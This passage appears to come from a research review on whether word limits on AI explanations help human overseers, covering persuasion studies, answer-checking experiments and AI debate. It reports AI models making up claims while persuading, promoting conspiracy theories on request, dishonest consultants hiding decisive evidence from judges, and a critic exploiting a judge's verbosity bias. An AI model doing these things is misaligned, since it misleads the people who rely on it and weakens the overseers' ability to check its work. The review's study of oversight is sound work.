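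The models were often less accurate when they made more claims. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to provide information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate in fact-checking fell from 78% to 62%. At those rates, the number of inaccurate claims per conversation rose from at most about two to at least nine. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop in accuracy. The models may have made things up when they ran out of accurate claims, so a limit on claims could make the remaining ones more reliable. This is a guess, because the researchers varied the instructions and did not test such a limit.

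The inaccurate claims do not seem to have been especially persuasive. One model, Llama 3.1 405B, was no more persuasive when the team told it to use fabricated information than when they told it to use real information. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give better evidence. In them, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly linked with persuasion. People who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied (correlation 0.05), and inaccurate claims were as closely linked as accurate ones with feeling that they had learned a lot.

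If listeners respond the same way to true and false claims, a cap that removes claims should weaken both true and false arguments. Its value would then again depend on p, the share of cases in which the AI argues for the truth.

A cap may also be useful if an AI learns from its success at persuading. In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues had open models write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points. It also added about one claim per conversation and lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, though nobody had asked for either. A limit on claims would stop a model from becoming more persuasive by adding claims, but selection would still favour anything else that persuades.

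### One message instead of a conversation

An overseer could also limit the AI to a single short message. In the same project, some participants read one persuasive message of 200 words instead of having a conversation. The later journal version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, reports that a message by GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by 6.9 points and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 3.6 points more, so the single message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. The results for GPT-4o were similar.

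Other studies are less consistent on how much conversation adds to persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found interactive formats more persuasive than single messages when other factors were equal, but it covered few studies and their results varied widely. Argyle et al. (2025) found that interaction with an AI had little more effect than one generic message. If they are right, limiting the AI to one message would hardly reduce persuasion.

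A ban on conversation also has a drawback that these experiments did not measure. It prevents an overseer from asking questions, which is one of the main ways to test an explanation, whether by probing a weak point or asking for a source. The participants mostly had no reason to do this, since they had no stake in the answer and no errors to find.

### Short messages can mislead

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used questions with correct answers, so its results cover both whether persuaders changed participants' answers and how accurate those answers were. Participants took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned money for correct answers. Most chatted with a persuader who argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. In the main experiment, the persuader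 was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who earned a bonus for success.

| Persuader | Words per question | Correct answers when arguing for the truth | Correct answers when arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Person | 14 | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70 | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude's messages were already short by the standards of most proposed caps. When Claude argued for the truth, people's accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points, and when it argued for a falsehood, their accuracy fell by 15.1. People would therefore do better with Claude than alone only if it argued for the truth more than about 55% of the time. When the human persuaders argued for a falsehood, they lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, even though they wrote only about 14 words, a fifth as much as Claude, to people who had no way to check the answer.

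The researchers then looked for features of the text that might explain why Claude was more persuasive than people. Word count seemed to explain part of the difference on its own, but not once they included other features. Only Claude's use of words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "definitely" still seemed to explain part of it. Similar words helped DeepSeek v3 in a follow-up experiment, where word count again made no clear difference. These analyses were exploratory, and the persuasive effect may come from something else that tends to accompany such words.

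In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, the AI used fewer words of this kind than people did, and adjusting for them did not reduce its advantage. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A speaker can give dozens of facts in a long discussion of housing policy, but may have little to say about a trivia question beyond how sure they are of the answer. If so, a cap on length would protect an overseer who asks simple factual questions less than one who asks for a long argument, because expressing confidence takes very few words.

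Participants became more resistant to Claude as the quiz went on. Its advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, mostly because people followed its wrong suggestions less often. The share of the time they followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after a question where it argued for the wrong answer and they stayed highly confident in the right one. An overseer who sees an AI argue for something obviously false may learn to distrust it, but only if the overseer knows at least some of the answers.

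### Same length, different persuasion

Explanations of similar length can differ in how much they steer people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The styles had similar average lengths and reading levels.

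People who saw explanations followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their overall accuracy did not change noticeably. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones. A cap on length or reading level would have treated the three explanation styles alike. But Marusich and colleagues cite earlier work in which telling a model to write less made its text less persuasive, so length probably matters somewhat, though style can matter separately.

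Two of these experiments compared the reading level of AI and human arguments, though none limited it. By the usual formula, Claude's messages in the quiz required about eight years of schooling to read, compared with three and a half for the human persuaders' messages. Claude was more persuasive, perhaps because its messages were harder to read. Liu and colleagues suggest that complicated language may make a speaker seem more expert.

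*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) analyzed arguments of about 250 words from an earlier experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which Claude 3 Opus was about as persuasive as human writers. Claude's arguments were harder to read, scoring 13.3 on the same school-grade scale compared with 12.2 for the human ones. They also used a more varied vocabulary and more moral language. Carrasco-Farré points out that the moral language may have made up for persuasiveness lost because the text was harder, so the similar results do not show that reading level has no effect.

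The model could also easily adjust its reading level. When prompted to write as an expert in persuasion, it produced arguments whose grade level did not differ from that of the human ones. An AI could probably meet a moderate reading-level cap in the same way, and these comparisons give little reason to think the cap would make it less persuasive.

### Months later

Most of the opinion change in the 2026 experiments was temporary. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants, and 2,782 people from the three political experiments rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the team could not distinguish from zero. *Levers* had found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

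This is reassuring for public opinion but less so for oversight, where people usually decide soon after getting the explanation. Once an overseer has approved a piece of software or rewarded an AI during training, a later change of mind may come too late. If a decision can wait, the overseer could return to it after some of the AI's influence has worn off. But the overseer would probably have forgotten the good reasons too, and so would need notes on the evidence.

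### Requiring accuracy instead of brevity

Another possible rule puts no limit on how much the AI says but requires it to be accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this rule in one of four experiments involving 3,996 Americans in total. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. Of these theories, 91% were rated false in a fact-check.

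With permission to invent evidence, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against them. In the next experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0. The AI still wrote about 1,250 words per conversation and made about as many substantive claims (12.0 on average, compared with 12.6). Among claims in favour of a theory, the share that was clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

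The accuracy rule therefore weakened false arguments much more than true ones. To compare it with a cap, suppose that a cap would reduce both effects by 30%, as in the constrained experiment. For a given p, the average movement of belief toward the truth is

p × (effect of true arguments) − (1 − p) × (effect of false arguments)

| Rule | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −6.9 points | +0.5 | +10.4 |
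| Cap that weakens all arguments by 30% | −4.9 | +0.4 | +7.3 |
| Accuracy instruction | −1.4 | +3.2 | +9.4 |

A cap that weakens all persuasive effects in the same proportion makes the average effect smaller but cannot change it from harmful to beneficial. The accuracy instruction can, and it also sacrifices less of the benefit when the AI is mostly honest. The cap's row is hypothetical because Hackenburg and colleagues did not test their constraint separately on true and false arguments, or on conspiracy theories.

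The figures for the accuracy instruction also have weaknesses. They come from comparing two experiments with separately recruited participants, whose average ages were 59 and 48, and the researchers treat the second experiment as exploratory. Part of the improvement came from the model not following its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and it often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as in the earlier experiment.

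An AI model could raise belief in conspiracy theories without making false claims, because true claims can also mislead. A speaker can select suspicious facts, leave out the context that explains them, or mention two events together to suggest a connection. Even when GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, most of its claims in favour of the theories were accurate. The most accurate quarter of those conversations still raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation. Checking each claim separately would miss this kind of deception.

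An accuracy instruction also works only if the AI follows it. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, and between 41% and 89% of their claims in favour of the theories were false. An overseer who doubts an AI's honesty therefore can't rely on telling it to be honest, but can enforce a length limit with a program that counts words.

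A separate fact-checker could enforce accuracy without the AI's cooperation, at least for claims about public facts. Costello and colleagues came close to testing this by having a second AI rebut the false claims after the misleading conversations. Among participants who had first talked with standard GPT-4o, the second conversation lowered belief by 15.4 points, to slightly below its original level. These participants had also just learned that the first AI might have lied to them, which may explain part of the drop.

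A cap could make such checking less work, since a fact-checker would have 12 claims to verify instead of 37. But it would also make the AI's omissions easier to excuse, so a checker would need to be free to add what the AI left out, even if that took more words than the original explanation.

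## Experiments in which people check AI answers of different lengths

In most everyday use, nobody has told the AI to persuade. It tries to answer correctly but is sometimes wrong, and the reader decides whether to believe it. Researchers who study this situation measure trust (what people report about the AI, such as how likely they think its answer is to be right), acceptance (how often they go along with the answer) or accuracy (how often their own verdict is correct). Any one of these can change without the others. A length cap that lowers trust or acceptance helps readers only if their accuracy does not fall.

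### Longer explanations and unearned confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people 40 questions each, along with a language model's answer and explanation for each question. They estimated the probability that each answer was right. About two-thirds of the participants saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and the rest saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. These models are old and answered only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions correctly.

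The explanations came in three lengths. With no length instruction, the models wrote a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Asked to use as few words as possible, the models wrote 24 to 34. For the shortest version, the team deleted the reasons and left about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in the long explanations than in the short ones, and more confident in the short ones than in the bare statements. The evidence for both differences was strong. In the comparison of long and short explanations, the data were 25 times more likely if length affected confidence than if it didn't.

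The longer text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, and the data favoured no real difference by about four to one.

The bare statements are a very weak baseline because the team assigned "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" regardless of how confident the model was. Readers of these statements could judge the answers only from their own knowledge of the question, and adding a paragraph of reasoning did not help them do better. The arbitrary wording may also have misled people in every version. A separate group who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored slightly higher, at 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities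 scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about reliability that the explanations did not convey.

Most participants could not have answered the exam questions alone. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which people without specialist knowledge got 35% of similar questions right, compared with about 25% from guessing. After seeing the explanation, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

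For judges like these, a length cap lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike. This helped in this experiment because people overestimated the models, but when p is high (the AI is usually right), it could lead judges to reject good answers.

Changing a few words helped people judge the answers more than changing the length did. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the stated confidence matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were more accurate and separated right answers from wrong ones better. Their final answers to the exam questions did not improve, because they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing the correct one. An overseer who only has to approve or reject answers would gain more, since that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. But the method requires someone to read the model's internal probability and make sure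 the wording reflects it.

### The apparent advantage of medium length

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported that people catch errors best in explanations of medium length. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers by GPT-5 to questions from a critical-thinking test. One question was whether a statement about free speech depends on a particular assumption. Each answer consisted of an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight answers were correct, and in the other seven the team had replaced the conclusion with a wrong one.

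The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the team sorted them into thirds by length. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant judged an answer correctly, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 71.5% (53–85) | 81.1% (72–88) | 79.5% (54–93) |
| AI wrong | 24.5% (13–42) | 54.2% (36–71) | 30.7% (17–49) |

Taken at face value, this result would be a good reason for asking an AI for medium-length explanations. Compared with long ones, they raised accuracy by 24 percentage points when the AI was wrong and did not lower it when the AI was right, so they would help at any value of p.

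Each question came with only one answer, of one length. The seven wrong answers were spread over three length groups, with two or three per group on average, so the peak in the middle may rest on two or three questions whose errors happened to be easy to see. The team's statistical model allowed for some questions being harder than others, but it could not fully separate difficulty from length because no question appeared at two lengths. The team would need more questions, or several versions of each, rather than more participants.

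The intervals for wrong answers also overlap. Even the medium-length answers did not make people good at catching errors, since 54% is close to chance. People did worse than chance with the short and long answers because they tended to go along with the AI.

The planted errors were also unusual because the team left the analysis intact, so a reader could catch a wrong conclusion by noticing that it contradicted the reasoning above it. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". An AI that is mistaken or trying to mislead will usually give reasons that lead to its conclusion. The experiment doesn't show which length would help a reader catch that kind of error.

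Friedman and colleagues did not test how well people would have done without the AI, but the questions call for careful reading more than specialist knowledge, so many participants could probably have solved them. The exam questions in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues were much harder for participants, so it is risky to assume that the best length in one setting is also the best in the other. The length labels also conflict, since the median answer in Friedman's experiment had 70 words, while PaLM 2's "long" explanations had a median of 64.

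### Acceptance when no answer is wrong

Maehigashi and Yamada (2025), in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, tested a wider range of lengths. Participants chose between routes after an AI had recommended one and explained why in Japanese. In the first experiment, explanations increased both trust and acceptance compared with no explanation, but 300-character explanations had no more effect than 100-character ones. The second experiment added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters, or roughly 25 and 500 English words by the researchers' conversion.

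People accepted more recommendations with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50. Acceptance did not differ between 100, 300 and 1,000 characters, and trust ratings did not change with length. Maehigashi and Yamada conclude that extra length stops affecting acceptance above about 100 characters. The exact point is uncertain because they report higher acceptance than at 50 characters only for the 300- and 1,000-character versions.

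If this holds elsewhere, cutting an explanation from 500 words to 50 would hardly change how often people accept it, so a cap would have to be extremely tight to have any effect. An overseer also should not rely on trust ratings to detect steering, because the longer explanations changed what people did without changing how much they said they trusted the AI.

But choosing a route is partly a matter of taste, and people could easily have done it alone. Someone who accepts a scenic route over a fast one hasn't made an error. People might have accepted more often because length itself swayed them, or because the longer explanation mentioned something they cared about, such as avoiding a steep hill. A 50-character cap protects people if length swayed them, but deprives them of a good reason if the content did. Without a correct answer, the experiment cannot distinguish these causes, so a levelling-off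 in acceptance is no evidence that moderate length leads to better decisions.

### Giving no explanation at all

The strictest limit allows the AI to give only its answer. Marusich and colleagues included this condition in their experiment on predicting students' results and strangers' incomes. Neutral explanations produced the clearest increase in reliance compared with the AI's prediction alone. Reliance was lower when the team asked GPT-4o for explanations in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style", perhaps because people found the text unconvincing.

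Participants had some ability to judge these cases themselves. About 30% of those who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% of those who saw neutral explanations and 23% of those who saw either of the two persuasive styles, though the difference could be due to chance. Since the explanations hardly affected accuracy, participants would have lost little without them. They could already see the facts about each person in a table, and the explanation mostly restated those facts in prose.

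*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a sharper trade-off, in which explanations raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. With an explanation and no sources, people answered correctly 78.2% of the time when the model was right and 17.2% when it was wrong. They were also less likely to ask a follow-up question when they saw an explanation. An explanation may make the matter feel settled, leaving people less curious about the evidence than a bare answer would.

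Palod and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation rather than only comparing an explanation with none. They had five groups of 25 people judge DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they knew the basic science but could seldom solve the problems. One group saw the model's full written reasoning and another saw a summary of it, which is close to a test of a length cap. Two more groups saw explanations written afterwards. One group's explanations argued for the answer, and the other's gave arguments on both sides. "False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

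| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Only the one-sided arguments led people to accept more wrong answers, by about 4 points. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that the full reasoning and the one-sided arguments are both persuasive without being informative, but their figures for the full reasoning look more favorable than that.

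Shortening the reasoning to a summary lowered acceptance of right answers by 9 percentage points and of wrong answers by 3. At those rates, people would judge answers more accurately with the summary than with the full reasoning only if the AI was right less than 25% of the time. But each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The effect of the summary may also depend on how much the reader already knows. When people said they already knew the answer, they judged 79% of cases correctly with the summary and 64% with the full reasoning. When they said they might solve the problem given time, they judged 52% correctly with the summary and 62% with the full reasoning. These subgroups are even smaller. Perhaps people who know the method can fill in the steps a summary leaves out, while people who only partly know it need to see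 them.

Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. When participants rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time, compared with 36% and 67% when they rated it unhelpful. An overseer who chose a length by asking readers what they found useful might therefore choose one that doesn't help them judge answers correctly.

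Only the two-sided explanation gave clearly better results than the bare answer in both columns. It gave readers a reason to doubt the AI, which shortening the one-sided argument would not have done. A tight length limit could make two-sided explanations impractical, since they must also include the case against the answer.

### Leaving part of the explanation out

Another way to shorten an explanation is to leave a gap on purpose, so that the reader has to think. Researchers call designs that prompt this thinking cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs, meant to make people engage with the AI's explanations, in an experiment with 199 people. People accepted wrong AI suggestions (overreliance) less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the explanations. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked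 best, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations in two studies. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each link had a length. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Participants received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation, or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with the baseline, but full explanations reduced it more. This counts against limiting the length of explanations, because people caught more of the AI's errors when they could read the full explanation.

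Readers of the exam explanations did not benefit in this way from extra text, probably because they could not check it. Anyone can add up the lengths along a suggested path, and most adults can recognise a spelling mistake once someone points to the word. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Across five studies with 731 people, overreliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to understand, and how much money was at stake. They suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because the explanations did not make checking easy enough.

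Results on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, fit this account, since these reasoning problems supply most of what a reader needs to solve them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people shown the model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, the highest rates among the four kinds of support tested. People still missed more than half of the errors, but the explanations helped them both accept correct answers and recover from wrong ones, which a cap that merely lowers confidence cannot do.

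So a word limit that cuts the part of an explanation a judge would use to check the answer may increase overreliance. For a path problem, that part is the list of lengths. For a claim about a software test, it might be the log entry showing that the test ran. A sensible rule would exempt this material from the limit.

### The same content at different lengths

In almost all these experiments, the shorter explanation also contained less information or came with a different question, so the content rather than the length may have made the difference. To test this, researchers have to change the number of words while keeping the information the same.

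*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) reports a randomised trial that tested the effect of length on human-written text. The researchers took ten reviews of scientific papers and made a "uselessly elongated" version of each, with more words but the same content. Evaluators then scored the quality of one version or the other. According to *WarrantScore* (2026), experts tended to rate the padded reviews more favourably. Language models may react similarly. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used models as judges and found that the presence of an explanation raised confidence regardless of its content.

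Length alone can therefore make a text seem better, even to experts, and a cap that removed only padding would remove some unearned trust without losing useful content. But there is no correct quality score for a review to compare ratings against, so the trial does not show that padding leads people to wrong verdicts.

None of these experiments gave people right and wrong AI answers in padded and unpadded versions and then scored their judgments of which were right. Friedman and colleagues recommend a similar experiment, with versions of about 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information. Including both readers who can solve the problems and readers who can't would help, because a sentence that is padding for one group may be useful to the other.

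## Debates judged under word limits

In the experiments on checking AI answers, readers had to find mistakes without help. In a debate, an opposing AI has a reason to find them, and it usually argues under a word limit. Most of these debates are about questions with known answers, so researchers can measure how often judges reach the right verdict as well as how often a speaker wins.

### Why the speeches are short

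Irving and colleagues wanted short statements partly because they thought one sentence was unlikely to manipulate anyone. Later researchers have had more practical reasons for limiting length. In many experiments, the debaters can read a story that the judge cannot see, to represent an advanced AI that knows things its overseer does not. Michael and colleagues point out that debaters with unlimited space could reveal the whole story, and the judge would then know as much as they did.

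Limits also keep the comparison with consultancy fair, because a debate has two speakers and would otherwise give the judge more to read. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) told debaters to stay within 100 words a turn to hold human judges' attention.

Most of these experiments apply one word limit throughout, so they can show whether debate works under that limit but not whether the limit helped. Only a few have compared different lengths.

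### Short arguments that nobody answered

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested arguments of at most 500 characters, or about 85 words. They paid 14 experienced writers to read long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about them. Each argument came with one to three excerpts from the passage, each up to 250 characters long. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had argued for.

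The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question. For each question, they saw the story alone, the story with excerpts for both answers, or the excerpts and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the excerpts but no arguments. The arguments gave no clear benefit, and a quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

One question was about what showed that a space pilot named Si was humble. The wrong answer was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending it made a short argument and accurately quoted lines about Si's lack of interest in the watch.

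Parrish and colleagues suggest that debaters may need to reply to each other. The writers worked independently, so nobody pointed out the weaknesses in the other side's argument. The time limit could also have mattered, although judges in pilot tests did about equally well with 60, 90 and 120 seconds. A later version with two turns did not help judges either.

### 750 characters a turn

Michael and colleagues had more success when they let skilled human debaters answer each other over several rounds. Judges never saw the stories, which averaged 27,700 characters, and relied on what the debaters wrote and quoted. Each 750-character turn could include up to 250 characters of quotation, which the system marked as genuine. Judges decided when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round. They were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

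The debates were also 68% as long as the consultancies, which matches the average number of rounds (2.7 compared with 4.0). But debaters wrote more in each round, and multiplying the averages suggests that a debate contained about 89% as much text from the experts as a consultancy did. The difference in evidence was larger, with debaters quoting about 61% as much of the story as consultants did.

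The team also tested GPT-4 as the debater and found no clear difference in judges' accuracy between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). The 2023 model often repeated quotations and was bad at lying. Judges chose correctly 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Current models are much more persuasive, so the results with human debaters are probably a better guide to them.

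### Evidence that consultants held back

In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict (about 13 of 25), the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The exact share is uncertain because there were so few sessions. But Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran similar experiments with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and traced 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy to the same cause.

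A lack of space does not explain these omissions. On average, consultants in the experiment by Michael and colleagues used 1,004 of the 1,500 characters they could write each round and 402 of the 500 they could quote. These averages include honest consultants, but they suggest that the dishonest ones usually had room for the decisive passage and chose to leave it out. A lower limit would not have stopped them, because they could leave the passage out of an argument of any length.

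The judge could ask for the missing evidence, and in some sessions careful questioning brought it out. But the answer was usually hard to interpret. Khan and colleagues explain that a judge who sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether the consultant is honest and has none to show, or is dishonest and hiding it.

In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing passage if they find it and recognise its importance. Michael and colleagues report that in 46% of wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. They expect such omissions to become less common as debaters become more skilled, but they expect consultants to get better at hiding things as their skill grows.

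### Model judges that favour longer arguments

Khan and colleagues limited each debater to 150 words per argument and each consultant to 300, so a three-round transcript could not exceed 900 words. They adopted these limits after an early experiment in which a second model criticised each argument so that the debater could improve it. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so the team couldn't tell whether quality or length explained the wins.

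The researchers ran a tournament in which GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Debaters with longer arguments had higher chess-style ratings, which were based on how often they won. The researchers conclude that the judge preferred longer arguments even when shorter ones were better and more truthful. The tournament supports this only in part, because longer arguments can hold more evidence and may have deserved some of their wins. It also measured who won, so it does not show how much less accurate the judge would be if both sides wrote long arguments.

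When the team asked for 100 words, Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 170. They therefore generated three candidates for every argument they needed and rejected those outside a range of 70 to 150 words. If too few remained, a program cut the longer ones short and added a note at the end to tell the judge that the argument was incomplete. The cut could fall in the middle of a quotation, and the remaining fragment could still pass the check for genuine quotes. In an invented example, "The captain trusted Gorb until he saw the forged papers" might become "The captain trusted Gorb".

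These models are from 2023, and today's are far more capable. But Kenton and colleagues still found a critic exploiting verbosity bias in their 2026 training runs.

People seem less affected by length than model judges. In a preliminary trial, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words, using 578 human judgments on 32 questions. Across all their trials with GPT-4 debaters, people judged between 86% and 92% of non-interactive debates correctly, so tripling the length probably changed their accuracy little. In an earlier survey of 16 judges, nine said longer debate arguments were easier to judge and six said length made no difference. A word limit that corrects a model judge's bias may therefore only deprive human judges of information.

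Long arguments can also be hard for a model to assess even when it has no preference for them. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) asked models to rank arguments from online debates and compared the results with a formal method that scores arguments by how they support and attack each other. With a basic prompt, the models ranked short arguments more accurately than long ones. Adding worked examples and reasoning steps to the prompt largely removed the difference. An overseer who uses a model as a judge could try these changes to the prompt before shortening the arguments.

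### From 30 to 300 words

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) varied the word limit from 30 to 300 in steps of 30. They used questions that often attract false answers, such as whether sharks can get cancer (they can). One AI explained the right answer neutrally, and another argued forcefully for a wrong one. A third then chose between the two answers and rated its confidence. The same model played all three roles in each test, and the researchers repeated the test with five small open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

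Their measure gives more weight to mistakes that the judge makes confidently:

confident misjudgment = total confidence in wrong verdicts ÷ total confidence in all verdicts

Suppose a judge answers ten questions, getting three wrong with a confidence of 0.9 each and seven right with a confidence of 0.6 each. The score is 2.7 ÷ 6.9, or 39%, although only 30% of the verdicts are wrong.

For most of the models, this score was lowest with a limit of 90 to 120 words. With higher limits, Mistral 7B's score climbed again, Phi-4's stayed fairly low, and the Llama and Granite models' scores were higher again at 300 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers lack the detail a judge needs to recognise the truth, while long ones leave more room for emotional and rhetorical appeals.

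The experiment shows that a word limit can be too low as well as too high, even when the judge is choosing between a truth and a falsehood of similar length. It is a poor basis for choosing a specific limit, because the questions were mostly simple factual ones, and a claim about a software design or a clinical trial would need more space. Also, neither side could reply to the other or show the judge a source.

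The honest AI was also instructed to be concise and avoid persuasion, while the dishonest one was instructed to sound certain. If the honest AI used less of the word limit when the limit was high, the dishonest one would have given longer answers, and verbosity bias could explain part of the rise. The score can also fall because the judge makes just as many mistakes but is less sure of them. That would help an overseer who sends doubtful cases to an expert, but not one who simply acts on the verdict.

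### How many rounds to allow

Limiting the number of rounds also shortens what a judge reads. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest judge, became clearly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same. But in consultancy, accuracy rose with more rounds. The researchers think the judge became less inclined to agree with the consultant as it asked more questions. A two-round limit would therefore have helped the weakest judge in debates but hurt judges in consultancies.

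Extra rounds also made essay marking worse. In *MADRAG* (2026), one AI argues for an essay's merits and another challenges it before a model judge gives a score. Adding a second round sharply reduced the judge's agreement with the reference scores, perhaps because the longer exchange drifted off topic and introduced contradictions.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested newer models as debaters, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic read the solution and said whether it was correct. A weaker model then gave the verdict. Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, and a single critique provided most of the benefit of debate. This fits the failure Parrish and colleagues reported. Their writers never saw the argument they were competing against, whereas this critic had read the solution and could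 respond to it immediately.

Human judges may need a minimum number of rounds more than a maximum. Michael and colleagues found that in 25% of wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's claims. In another 8%, the judge had stopped immediately after changing which side they favored. They suggest requiring one more round in both situations. Seven of the 16 judges surveyed by Khan and colleagues said more than three rounds would be useful.

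### Contested claims and newer models

Overseers often have views on the questions they judge, whereas few people have an opinion about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore chose 121 factual claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, using scientific sources the team supplied. Each session had three rounds.

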